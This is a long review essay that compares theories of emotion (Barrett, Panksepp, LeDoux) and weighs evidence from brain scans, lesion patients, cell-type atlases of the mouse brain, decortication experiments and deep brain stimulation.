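Barrett's theory starts from core affect, the sense of feeling pleasant or unpleasant and worked up or calm. She regards this as a basic mammalian capacity, which people turn into emotions by using concepts. Someone about to give a speech, for example, may have a pounding heart and feel unsettled. The person feels afraid if the brain interprets this using the concept of fear, or excited if it uses the concept of excitement.

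The review *Understanding Emotions* describes the later version of the theory, in which the brain constantly predicts what is about to happen and what to do about it, and corrects itself when signals from the body or the outside world don't fit. Emotion concepts are part of the prediction, rather than labels that a person adds to a finished feeling. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, a recent restatement of the theory, explains that people learn these concepts from their own past, from other people, or both.

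*Of Mice and Men* (Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues, 2007) compares emotions with colours. Wavelengths of light form a continuous range, but people see distinct bands such as red and yellow, and Barrett's group thinks language helps explain where the bands fall. They think evolution gave humans core affect and the ability to form categories, while the particular categories may vary between cultures. They do not regard emotions as imaginary or purely cultural.

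Barrett rejects the idea that each emotion is a natural kind, a category that would exist even if nobody perceived it. If fear were a natural kind, she argues, instances of fear should either look alike in the body and brain or have the same cause. She thinks the evidence supports neither possibility.

### What bodily measurements and brain scans show

In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018), Erika Siegel, Barrett and colleagues tested whether each emotion has its own pattern of bodily responses. They pooled 202 experiments in which researchers had induced an emotion in healthy adults and recorded responses such as heart rate and sweating. The participants' bodies responded, but the patterns did not reliably distinguish one emotion from another, such as fear from anger.

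Panksepp had not expected the heart and sweat glands to carry much information about which emotion was present, because they respond to general controls that rouse or calm the whole body. When Barrett first made her case in 2006, she used two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, of brain scans. K. Luan Phan and colleagues (2002) had pooled 55 studies and found amygdala activity in about 60% of those on fear. Fionnuala Murphy and colleagues (2003) had pooled 106 and found it in only about 40% of the fear studies. The amygdala also responds to things that are merely new, so activity there is not a specific sign of fear.

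LeDoux agrees with Barrett that the evidence for a dedicated circuit behind each human emotion is weak, but he rejects the argument from brain scans for that conclusion. A scanner averages the activity of many neurons. If the cells for two emotions lay side by side, the scans would look the same even though the circuits were separate.

More recent studies have looked for patterns across the whole brain. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (Tor Wager and colleagues, 2015) analysed 148 studies with 2,159 participants. Its statistical model identified which of five emotions a study had investigated 66% of the time, compared with about 20% by guessing. Each emotion had a typical pattern, but it spread over the cortex, thalamus, amygdala and other structures. Feng Zhou, Benjamin Becker and colleagues (2021) scanned 67 people while they looked at frightening pictures,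 and used the scans to predict how afraid they said they were. Accurate prediction required many regions, including prefrontal cortex and the PAG, and the pattern for fear differed from the one for unpleasant feelings in general.

These data clearly show no single fear centre. They also fit poorly with Panksepp's view that the feeling arises beneath the cortex, although a scan can't separate the regions that produce a feeling from those that react to it. But they are a problem for Barrett too. In 2017 she, Elizabeth Clark-Polner and Timothy Johnson replied that such a pattern is a statistical summary, which need not appear in any instance of fear, much as no family has 2.4 children. They are right, but the models could not have done better than chance if episodes of fear were no more like each other than like episodes of anger.

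### Panksepp's reply

In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, Panksepp mainly objected that Barrett had relied on the wrong kind of evidence. Scans show the brain activity that accompanies an emotion, while stimulating the brain with an electrode can cause one, and he counted only about 2% of her research references as animal work on emotion. He also thought that functional MRI is better at capturing thought than feeling, because it follows changes over seconds and requires people to lie still, so they can't sob or lash out. He preferred positron-emission tomography (PET), which averages activity over minutes and lets people work themselves into an emotion first. In a 2000 PET study by Antonio Damasio and colleagues, sadness, fear, anger and joy accompanied activity in different deep brain regions, while blood flow fell in much of the cortex.

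Panksepp also argued that one pleasant and one unpleasant state are too few. Drugs such as Valium reduce fear but do little for separation distress, while low doses of opioids reduce separation distress but do little for fear. The early psychiatric drugs that worked for general anxiety were different from those that stopped panic attacks. He asked how this could be if all bad feelings come from a single state. He reversed Barrett's argument, suggesting that the separate emotions might be the natural categories, and "positive" and "negative" the ones people construct for ease of communication.

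The drug results show that the brain has more than one kind of distress, but they don't refute Barrett, because her group allows that many brain states can underlie an unpleasant feeling. That flexibility makes it harder to derive precise predictions, though. Panksepp's theory had led him to predict that sad people would have low opioid activity in the brain, which a scanning study later supported, and he doubted that a theory built on core affect could be as precise.

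Barrett and her colleagues replied that electrical stimulation gives inconsistent results in people as well as in animals. Their most striking example is a 1978 study by Eric Halgren and colleagues, in which 36 patients received 3,495 stimulations of the temporal lobe, including the amygdala. Only 267 produced any mental experience, and only 35 led the patient to report an emotion such as fear or anger. Patients' experiences depended more on their personalities than on the position of the electrode. These results undermine the idea that stimulating the amygdala reliably produces fear. They are weaker evidence against Panksepp's view, because he thought the best sites for evoking emotion lay deeper than the amygdala.

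But the effects of stimulating deeper sites also vary. Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure below the thalamus, and Panksepp cited cases in which stimulation in this area caused sudden depression. In *Corrections to Panksepp (2008)*, Barrett and Lindquist point out that only 5 to 10% of patients became depressed even in the studies that report this effect, and that other studies report mania.

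The two sides disagree about what one set of rat experiments shows. In the late 1960s Elliot Valenstein and colleagues found that stimulating the hypothalamus could make a rat eat food pellets but not the same pellets ground into a mash, which a hungry rat would accept. If they removed the pellets, the rat might start drinking or gnawing wood instead, and it went on doing so after they put the pellets back. Barrett's group concludes that the stimulation had not made the rat hungry. Panksepp denied that the findings contradicted him, and his theory gave him a good answer, since it treats SEEKING as a general urge to pursue things that can attach to whatever is at hand.

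In *Cognitive Conceptualism* (2008), Panksepp complained that Barrett's group had misrepresented his views. Barrett and Lindquist accepted that animals seek some kinds of brain stimulation and avoid others, but took this as evidence of a general good or bad state rather than a particular emotion.

### Patient S.M.

The most discussed person in this debate is S.M., an American woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten her when she was 44.

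She had said for years that she hated snakes, but in an exotic pet shop she held one for over three minutes and asked 15 times to touch larger ones, which an employee had warned her might bite. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. In a haunted house she led a group of strangers through the dark, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters and startled one of them by poking it in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout but said she was excited, as if on a roller coaster. Ten scary film clips also produced little or no fear, though other clips made her laugh or cry out in disgust.

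The researchers then gave her an electronic diary that asked her three times a day to rate how well each of 50 emotion words described her. Over three months and 156 entries, she consistently gave "afraid", "scared", "nervous" and "fearful" the lowest possible rating, along with "guilty" and "ashamed". "Fearless" had the highest average rating. She had been in danger before, when robbers held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint.

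Feinstein and colleagues think that the damage cut the link between the cortical areas that recognise a snake and the deeper circuits that produce a fear response, but left both intact. They predicted that a threat from inside the body, such as the pain of a heart attack, might still frighten her, because it could reach the brainstem without passing through the amygdala. Two years later they tested this by asking S.M. and two other patients with the same kind of damage to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which feels like suffocating. Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) reported that people without a working amygdala could feel terror. All three patients panicked, compared with three of 12 healthy volunteers.

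Panksepp's theory can accommodate this, since his FEAR system also runs through the hypothalamus and PAG, which S.M. still has. But her case suggests that the brain triggers fear of a snake and fear of suffocation differently, which adds to the evidence from mice that FEAR is not one system. Panksepp could attribute the reaction to suffocation to a separate panic system, but the patients reported fear.

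LeDoux's theory does not easily explain S.M.'s lack of fear in the haunted house. She knew that the films would scare most people, and she understood what fear is. If the cortex produces the feeling, that knowledge might have been enough to make her feel at least some fear. LeDoux can reply that her cortex had no defensive state to represent. But he says that survival circuits contribute indirectly to feelings, and in S.M. losing one part of a circuit removed almost all of the feeling. His theory explains the carbon dioxide result more easily, because he expected several defence circuits.

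S.M. also had most of what Barrett's theory requires. She had the concept of fear and was highly aroused in the haunted house, but she felt excitement. She may have constructed a different emotion from the same arousal, but that doesn't explain why she repeatedly failed to construct fear when she had no such difficulty with anger, sadness or disgust.

Barrett answers in *Patient SM* that the deficit is narrower than it looks. S.M. recognises fear in voices and postures, and in faces too if someone tells her to look at the eyes. She is reluctant to see a doctor or dentist after painful treatment. Other people with the same disease, including one known as A.M., behave normally in response to threats. S.M.'s brain is also abnormal outside the amygdala. Barrett adds that S.M. has relied for nearly two decades on the scientists who study her, and wonders whether she knows what they expect to find.

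Some of these points are better than others. Recognising fear in other people is different from feeling it. On Barrett's theory, a state becomes fear by being categorised as fear. S.M. says that she worries, but does not use the word "fear" for her own experiences, so it is odd for Barrett to count her dread of the dentist as fear. The other patients are stronger evidence. If A.M. can respond normally to threats without an amygdala, some other part of the brain must be able to take over its role, at least in people who lose it gradually.

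### Where the disagreement lies

The dispute has continued, and its first participants never agreed on terms. The review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* describes how the argument over whether emotions are separate categories or vary along broad dimensions has spread into research on animals. Edmund Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects Panksepp's list for a different reason. He thinks a fixed response such as flight needs no emotion, and that emotions matter when an animal must work out how to reach a reward or avoid a punishment.

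*My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* reports that most researchers now accept that animals have emotions, if an emotion is defined as a reaction that prepares the body to act. They disagree mostly about whether animals have feelings. The table shows how this distinction applies to the three main positions.

| | Panksepp | LeDoux | Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do mammals share circuits for motivated action? | Yes, at least seven emotional ones, and others for hunger and thirst | Yes, at least for defence, feeding, fluid balance, temperature and reproduction | Yes for some actions, such as mating, nursing and freezing |
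| Does each basic emotion have its own circuit? | Yes | No | No |
| Where do feelings arise? | In the subcortical circuits | In cortical networks that represent the body's state | In networks that span cortex and deeper regions |
| What does a rat feel when it meets a cat? | A form of fear | Unknown, perhaps something crude | Possibly no more than a bad, aroused state |

Despite the heated exchange, Barrett's group accepts that research has mapped the circuits for sexual and maternal behaviour well, and that the brain has identifiable circuits for freezing and for pursuing rewards. They doubt that freezing is a sign of fear, because the animal may be staying alert while it works out what a strange sound or smell means. They see little evidence of a circuit for play and, much like LeDoux, regard attack as several behaviours.

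Much of this dispute does not affect whether humans have kept the drives of other mammals. Even if a rat avoids a cat without feeling afraid, the circuit that produces the avoidance can still be homologous to one in people.

Barrett's anatomical objections are relevant because they concern what the circuits do. Attack depends on the periaqueductal grey (PAG) in cats, but damaging it in rats reduces attacks only slightly and briefly. The human cortex also sends more fibres directly to the brainstem and spinal cord than a rat's does, which gives it more control over behaviour that the deeper circuits organise.

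## The view that cortex grows by copying and drive circuits by adding cell types

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) argue that evolution enlarges the cortex by repeating the same few kinds of neuron, but enlarges the hypothalamus and brainstem by adding new kinds. If they are right, a species could evolve an enormously larger cortex without changing its drives.

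### Learning and steering

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who study gene activity in brain cells at the Broad Institute, took their framework from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the human brain's volume to a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless early in life, but experience gradually adjusts its connections until the output helps the animal. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. Its mostly inborn circuits produce some behaviour directly and send the learning subsystem the rewards and other signals that train it.

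In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains how similar learning subsystems can produce very different animals. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems reward different things. The steering subsystem also needs its own senses. Genes can't determine which cortical neurons will represent a hawk, so a mouse that has to flee from the first hawk it sees needs a separate, inborn detector. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, responds to motion and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

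Chen and Macosko move the boundary slightly by adding the pallidum, which receives much of the striatum's output, to the steering subsystem. They thank Byrnes for the idea, and most of the data they discuss were already published, so they are trying to explain a known pattern rather than independently testing his theory.

### Counting the neuron types in a mouse brain

The pattern comes from two atlases of the whole mouse brain, both published in December 2023, which define a cell type by the genes its cells use. For one of them, *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023), a team led by Chen and Macosko measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei, using tissue from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. A computer grouped similar nuclei and kept splitting the groups until fewer than three clear marker genes separated one from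 the next. The result was 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neurons, which the team estimates is about 90% of what there is to find.

The team then measured gene activity across 101 thin slices of brain to locate the clusters. The midbrain had the greatest diversity, followed by the hypothalamus and the two lower parts of the brainstem, the pons and medulla. The PAG was among the most diverse of the smaller structures.

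The second atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023), used whole cells instead of nuclei. It sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters, nested within broader subclasses and classes. The table gives its counts for the main groups of neurons.

| Group of neurons | Classes | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitatory: cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 4 | 38 | 517 |
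| Inhibitory: cortex, striatum and pallidum | 7 | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 6 | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory: thalamus and habenula | 2 | 10 | 148 |
| Excitatory and modulatory: midbrain and hindbrain | 6 | 84 | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory: midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 4 | 75 | 1,040 |

The second and third rows overlap, because one class spans the pallidum and the front of the hypothalamus. The table omits the granule cells of the cerebellum, which are extremely numerous but very uniform.

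Neurons are distributed differently from neuronal clusters. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) uses totals of 12.6 million neurons in the mouse cortex, 41.8 million in the cerebellum and 16.4 million in the rest of the brain. The cortex and cerebellum therefore contain 77% of the neurons, while the three rows for the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain 74% of the neuronal clusters. Those rows include a few types from other places, such as the cerebellum, but too few to change this difference.

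Uneven sampling doesn't explain the contrast. Yao and colleagues found that the number of clusters in a region did not correlate with the number of cells they sampled there. They also lost many large midbrain and hindbrain neurons, which break easily when researchers separate tissue into single cells, so they may have undercounted the types in those regions.

The distribution of cell types also fits the idea of copying. Neighbouring areas of cortex share most of their types, whereas Langlieb and colleagues could place 60% of their mapped clusters in three or fewer small structures each. A single cortical area contains more types than many single cell groups in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which makes sense if each cortical area has most of the cortex's full set while each small cell group has a few types of its own.

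Some regions fit the division less well. Chen and Macosko group the thalamus with the hypothalamus among the most diverse regions, but Yao and colleagues found few cell types in the thalamus. Part of the amygdala, which Byrnes counts as a learning region, has neurons that closely resemble those at the front of the hypothalamus.

### The scaling rule

Chen and Macosko describe the relation between neurons and neuron types as a power law, the same kind of equation that describes how brain parts change in size:

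T = cN^k

Here T is the number of neuron types in a region, N is the number of neurons and c is a constant. The exponent k determines how quickly the number of types grows with the number of neurons. Chen and Macosko put k below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions, but give no values in their text. The exponents and regions in this example are invented.

| | Learning region, k = 0.1 | Steering region, k = 1.1 |
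|---|---|---|
| Neurons at first | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Types at first | 100 | 200 |
| Neurons after tenfold growth | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Types after tenfold growth | 126 | about 2,500 |
| Neurons per type, before and after | 10,000, then 79,000 | 500, then 400 |

The learning region gains about a quarter more types, and the steering region ends up with more than twelve times as many.

If a region grew purely by copying, it would gain neurons but no new types, and the exponent would be 0. Suppose instead that it grows by adding separate circuits, each with 5,000 neurons and ten new cell types. Ten circuits have 50,000 neurons and 100 types, and a hundred circuits have 500,000 neurons and 1,000 types. The exponent is 1 because there are always 500 neurons per type.

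An exponent above 1 would mean that a region has fewer neurons per type as it grows. Chen and Macosko don't explain why that should happen. They think each type needs enough cells to survive injury and send a clear signal, which suggests that the number of neurons per type should stay roughly constant. If new circuits reused some existing types, the exponent would fall below 1. Their reasoning therefore supports a steering exponent of about 1 at most, which would still be much higher than the cortical exponent.

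### Why copying takes few new instructions

Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to how much genetic instruction each kind of growth requires. Cortical neurons come from dividing progenitor cells in the embryo. If every progenitor divides once more before it starts making neurons, the cortex gets roughly twice as many neurons, while the instructions for making each type stay the same. Genes don't have to specify what the extra cortex will represent, because it learns that from its inputs. They think this explains how the human cortex could outgrow the chimpanzee's in only about six million years.

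Copying a reflex circuit doesn't produce a new reflex. The swallowing circuit in the medulla activates dozens of head muscles in the right order. It also needs input about breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway, and about what is in the mouth and stomach. A second copy of this circuit would not make the animal vomit or sneeze, because each of these behaviours has its own inputs, outputs and timing. Some also have to work before the animal can practise them.

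Chen and Macosko compare the steering subsystem to tax software, in which programmers must write a separate rule for every special case. They liken the cortex to an artificial neural network, which engineers can enlarge without changing much of its code. Chen and Macosko extend the comparison to AI alignment, arguing that current models have nothing as elaborate as a steering subsystem.

The argument about information is good, but it doesn't show that every new behaviour needs a new cell type. A mutation can change how strongly an existing type responds to a hormone, or how many connections it makes. New types may also require less genetic information than the argument implies. Yao and colleagues found that combinations of transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes on or off, distinguish neuron types well. Using 534 of the genes for these proteins, a computer assigned cells to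 the right subclass 94% of the time. Ten genes, each either on or off, allow 1,024 combinations, so a new combination of existing genes could distinguish a new type. Most of the added information would specify what the new type connects to and what it responds to.

### Regions of one brain and the history of many

Chen and Macosko support their rule with a graph that plots the number of neuron types in each region of the mouse brain against the number of neurons there. The graph covers only one species, and a rule about how regions differ within a species need not hold for how they evolve. A human liver has far more cells than a retina and far fewer cell types, but we can't infer from this how the number of types changes when a species evolves a larger liver. Similarly, the graph shows that a mouse's hypothalamus has more neuron types for its size than its cortex does, but not which of them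 gained types faster as mammals evolved.

The neuron counts are also rough. They come from *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain* (Erö, Gewaltig and colleagues, 2018), which used an algorithm to estimate them from stained tissue. Direct counts existed for only about 4% of brain regions, and often differed by as much as a factor of three. According to *A method to estimate the cellular composition of the mouse brain*, Erö's group distrusted the published regional figures and constrained its estimates only with whole-brain totals. Errors this large couldn't hide the contrast between cortex and hypothalamus, but they could easily change an exponent.

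The two atlas teams have drawn nearly opposite conclusions about how cell types evolved. Yao and colleagues suggest that the hypothalamus and brainstem are older and serve survival, so natural selection has kept their many types much the same. They think the types in the cortex, striatum, thalamus and cerebellum have expanded and diversified faster. Chen and Macosko think the number of types has stayed about the same in the cortex and cerebellum and is still rising in the steering subsystem. Either history could have produced the cell types found in mice today, because a region with many types may have acquired them long ago or may still be gaining them.

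To settle this, researchers would have to count the cell types in the same region of several species, using the same method. Chen and Macosko say, without giving counts, that the cortex, the cerebellum and the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fruit fly's brain, have each kept similar numbers of types over evolutionary time. The lamprey atlas has far fewer types than the mouse atlases, but it was also built from far fewer cells, and smaller samples miss more rare types. Comparing the human and mouse hypothalamus would be a more direct test. If the steering exponent were above 1 across species, a hypothalamus with ten times as many neurons should have more than ten times as many types.

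### What the number of types measures

Chen and Macosko treat the number of cell types in a region as a sign of how much its inborn circuits do. Some evidence from rodents supports this. Researchers can make an animal thirsty or nauseous by stimulating particular groups of cells, and one group of dopamine neurons in the midbrain seems to respond to social isolation. But the functions of most types are unknown. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* notes that a substantial fraction of the types it lists have hardly been studied with modern methods.

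Some cell types also differ from each other much more than others do. Chen and Macosko call the steering types "highly discrete", but Yao and colleagues found that types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain are closely related, while the cortex and cerebellum have fewer types with larger differences between them. They add that some of their clusters may not be true cell types.

Counting broader groups can help check whether fine splitting produced the contrast. The three rows for the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain 74% of the neuronal subclasses, the same share as for clusters, but only 55% of the classes. The contrast therefore remains at the subclass level but is much weaker at the class level.

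Some of the diversity may reflect where neurons formed more than what they do. Neurons that are close together tend to have similar gene activity. Neurons in the medulla still use Hox genes, which help lay out the body from head to tail in the embryo. Two neurons that do the same work at different points along the medulla could therefore count as different types. Nobody knows how much this inflates the count of cell types in the brainstem.

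Verasztó and colleagues matched neurons' gene activity to their shape and electrical firing, using cells in which all three had been measured. They reduced 4,804 neuronal types to 458 combinations of shape and firing pattern, or about one for every ten types. Types that share a combination aren't necessarily redundant, because neurons with the same shape and firing pattern can release different chemicals or connect to different places. The researchers also extrapolated to the rest of the brain from recordings in the visual and motor cortex, so they could have missed distinctions that exist only in the hypothalamus.

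A single cell type can also serve more than one behaviour, as one type of hypothalamic neuron does for mounting and attack in mice. The number of types in the cortex is a poor guide to what an animal can do, because most cortical abilities depend on learned connections. Learning French, for example, doesn't add new types of neuron. The number of types better indicates how much of a region's organisation is inborn than how complex its work is.

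### The drives are not frozen

Chen and Macosko argue that natural selection still favoured new steering cell types as the cortex grew, because an inborn response spares an animal the danger and delay of trial and error. They say that even the midbrain, a highly conserved region, has gained new types recently, and cite a 2022 study of human dopamine neurons by Kamath and colleagues. Some of these neurons send dopamine to the striatum, so a new type among them might affect what people learn to pursue. Byrnes also says that the drive circuits have changed, with both subsystems expanding dramatically since the ancestors of humans and insects separated about 700 million years ago.

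Chen and Macosko think that the steering subsystem changes slowly compared with learning. Caribou, for example, time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants grow earlier, but the caribou still arrive at the same time of year. People likewise have a taste for high-calorie food that suited their ancestors better than it suits people who can get such food easily.

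These examples involve changes over decades or, at most, a few thousand years. They show that inborn drives can lag behind a sudden change in the environment, but they are poor evidence about whether drives changed over the far longer period since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. The cortex grew a great deal in that time, and the drives may have changed too. Chen and Macosko count compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the drives of the steering subsystem, and these are plausible candidates for such changes. Their theory explains how the cortex could have grown without the drives changing, but it doesn't predict that the drives stayed the same.

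## Whether emotion and motivation need the cortex

Panksepp and LeDoux would both expect an animal that had lost its cortex to still eat, flee and fight, because the circuits that drive these behaviours lie below the cortex. The two would disagree about whether the animal felt anything while doing so, because only Panksepp located feelings below the cortex.

Removing the cortex (decortication) leaves the hypothalamus and brainstem in place, and usually most of the striatum and amygdala. If a decorticate animal still looks for food or company, those behaviours don't require a cortex. But the hypothalamus and brainstem may not be enough to produce them, since the striatum and amygdala could also contribute.

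### Cats and rats without a cortex

The American physiologist Philip Bard removed the cortex from cats in 1928. *Affect before diagnosis* recounts that they flew into extreme rages at stimuli an intact cat would barely notice. Bard then cut away more of the forebrain, and the rages continued as long as he spared the rear of the hypothalamus. A cat evidently doesn't need a cortex to hiss, arch its back and strike out, and the cortex probably holds these responses back in an intact cat.

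The psychiatrist Jules Masserman doubted that the behaviour produced by stimulating the hypothalamus involved any emotion. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, describes his experiments on cats. A cat stimulated while drinking milk or licking its fur showed signs of emotion but more or less carried on with what it was doing. The signs stopped as soon as the current did, and they stayed the same when Masserman changed the cat's surroundings. He thought they had no more emotional value than a muscle contracting under a current. This may be true of the sites he chose, but a muscle twitch would not explain why other animals learn to turn off a current that makes them lunge or flee. In some animals, Masserman and two colleagues got a stronger response by stimulating part of the cortex at the same time as the hypothalamus, so the cortex can strengthen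 emotional behaviour as well as restrain it.

Play is a harder test than rage, because a rat has to respond to what its partner does. Young rats pounce on each other's backs and wrestle until one pins the other to the floor. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues removed the whole cortex from newborn rats and later watched them play (*Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, 1994). When two decorticated rats played together, they pinned each other about half as often as normal rats did, and each pin was shorter. But decorticated rats invited play as much as normal rats did, and a platform that registered movement showed no difference in overall vigour. When a decorticated rat played with a normal one, the two did not differ in how often they pinned each other.

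The decorticate rats seem to have lost more of their sense of touch and skill than of their interest in playing. Rats that had lost only the parietal cortex, which in rats handles touch from the body, pinned 65% less often than normal but pounced on their partners' backs about as much. Numbing the skin of the back made normal rats pin less and rats with parietal damage stop pinning altogether. Removing the frontal cortex made pins shorter but not less frequent. A pin requires one rat to pounce and the other to feel the pounce and roll over, so two rats with impaired touch would complete fewer pins. That might also explain why a normal partner helped.

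Panksepp also asked 16 graduate students to watch pairs of rats for half an hour and work out which one had lost its cortex at three days old. *Affect before diagnosis* reports that 12 of the 16 wrongly picked the intact rat, usually because the decorticate rat seemed more engaged and curious. Guessing would produce 12 or more wrong answers only about 4% of the time, so the students had probably noticed a real difference and misread it. Their mistake is good evidence that a rat can explore eagerly without a cortex, but half an hour of watching would not reveal most deficits, so it is weak evidence that the rats had lost little.

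Decorticate animals can learn. Researchers have conditioned decorticate rabbits and dogs, and Davis and Montag note that rats without a cortex still find stimulation deep in the brain rewarding. In Byrnes's terms, these animals have lost much of the learning subsystem but still have the striatum, which may be enough for simple learning.

Panksepp's rats lost their cortex so early that the rest of the brain could have developed differently to compensate, which may explain why they still played. Bard's cats had grown up with a cortex and began to rage soon after losing it, before their brains had much time to rewire, so compensation is unlikely to explain their rage.

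### The periaqueductal gray and play

If a rat can play without its cortex, some deeper region must organise the play. In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns*, Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023) tested the periaqueductal gray (PAG) in young rats. They tickled the rats and encouraged them to chase a hand. Rats that enjoy one of these games usually enjoy the other, and they chirp during both.

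The researchers first injected four rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, to shut down the PAG. The rats chirped less when someone tickled their backs and were less willing to chase the hand. Tickling their bellies, a stronger stimulus, still produced some calls, so they had not lost the ability to chirp. Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, had similar effects in six rats but also disturbed their movement.

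The team then recorded from 85 neurons in the PAG of five rats. A rat lies on its back and receives a lot of touch during belly tickling, but runs and receives almost none during a chase. A neuron that signalled only touch should therefore respond mainly to tickling, and one that drove running mainly to the chase. One group of 16 neurons fired strongly during both. They were concentrated in the lateral column, one of several strips that run the length of the PAG. These neurons responded less when the researchers tickled rats on a high, brightly lit platform, which makes them anxious and unwilling to play. The drop was small, from a median of about 11 to 9 spikes a second, but consistent across cells. The neurons' activity seems to match the rat's playful mood more closely than its sensations or movements.

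Finally, the team used light to switch off neurons in the lateral column. The rats chirped less when tickled, and while the light was on, three of them spent less time than control rats playing with other rats. The result for social play is tentative because there were so few animals, and the overall test of whether the light affected the two groups differently was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

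These experiments are good evidence that normal play depends on the PAG, but they don't show that the urge to play begins there. In cats, the PAG is the last stage of the pathway for attack. If it is also the last stage of the pathway for play, blocking it would stop play wherever the urge arose. Gloveli and colleagues think that the lateral PAG works together with the hypothalamus, the amygdala and parts of the cortex. They also point out that blocking the PAG disrupted play far more than removing the cortex does. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the drugs took effect suddenly in a brain that had developed normally, whereas Panksepp's rats had weeks to adapt.

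### Children born without most of their cortex

Hydranencephaly is the nearest human equivalent of decortication. The child loses most or all of the cerebral hemispheres before birth, usually because their blood supply fails, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem and other deep structures survive. Most of these children die in infancy, and doctors have routinely described the survivors as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware.

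The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues challenged this practice in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999). They examined four children with little or no cortex and judged all of them conscious by the standards of an ordinary neurological examination.

In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker (2007) drew on a larger but less formal body of evidence. He joined an internet group for parents of children with hydranencephaly, read more than 26,000 of their messages and kept about 1,200 that described the children's behaviour. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families on a trip to Disney World and filmed for four hours. The children, aged ten months to five years, smiled and laughed when they seemed pleased, and cried or arched their backs when they didn't. A familiar adult could lead a child from smiling through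 giggling to great excitement. Some children preferred a particular toy or tune, and some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise or pressed switches that set off their favourite toys.

Parents may see meaning in movements that a stranger would call random, and families who join such a group may have the least severely affected children. Merker observed the children himself, which partly addresses the first worry, but he was not a blinded observer. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, object that he did not analyse the children's brain scans or measure their responses systematically. The switches would have been a good place to start measuring. Merker presumed that the children had learned what the switches did, and a researcher could test this by disconnecting the toy for a while and counting how often a child pressed.

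The children may also have some working cortex. Merker noted that remnants can survive at the back of the brain, at the base of the temporal lobes and along the midline as far as the medial frontal cortex. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* includes a scan showing part of the frontal lobe, and raises the possibility that this remnant produces awareness. But Solms and Panksepp (2012) write in *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* that, according to autopsies, such remnants are scarred, disconnected from the thalamus and unable to function. They add that the children are blind even when visual cortex survives.

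A child's blindness suggests that any remaining visual cortex doesn't work, but remaining frontal cortex matters more to the question of emotion. In mice, the medial prefrontal cortex is the strongest cortical source of input to the lateral hypothalamus, so even a small working piece of it might affect emotional behaviour. Autopsies of other children can't show what cortex the children Merker met still had. Researchers would need to scan and test those same children.

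Reorganisation is a problem here too, because a brainstem that develops without a cortex may take on work the cortex would normally do. These children's abilities are therefore good evidence of what the human brainstem can do, but weaker evidence of what it does in other people.

### Electrical stimulation deep in the human brain

Surgeons sometimes have medical reasons to place electrodes deep in the brains of adults, who can describe what they feel. Bejjani, Damier and colleagues treated 20 people with Parkinson's disease by stimulating the subthalamic nucleus (*Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation*, 1999). Each electrode had four contacts, which the doctors tested one at a time. One patient was a 65-year-old woman with no history of depression. Her lowest left contact was 2 millimetres below the point where stimulation relieved her symptoms, in the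 substantia nigra, a midbrain structure just beneath the target.

Within five seconds of the current starting, the patient's face showed profound sadness. She cried and said, "I don't want to live any more, I'm disgusted with life." The despair lifted less than 90 seconds after the doctors switched off the current, and for the next five minutes she laughed, joked and playfully pulled the examiner's tie. The doctors repeated the test on two later days without telling her whether the current was real. The real current brought the despair back each time, and pretending to start or stop it had no effect. None of the other 19 patients became depressed during testing.

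The current clearly caused her despair, but the feeling may have depended on activity elsewhere in the brain. PET scans during stimulation showed more blood flow in the left orbitofrontal cortex (above the eyes), the right parietal cortex, the amygdala and the thalamus. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the current may have affected neurons that influence the prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex through the thalamus. They could not tell whether it excited or inhibited fibres in the substantia nigra.

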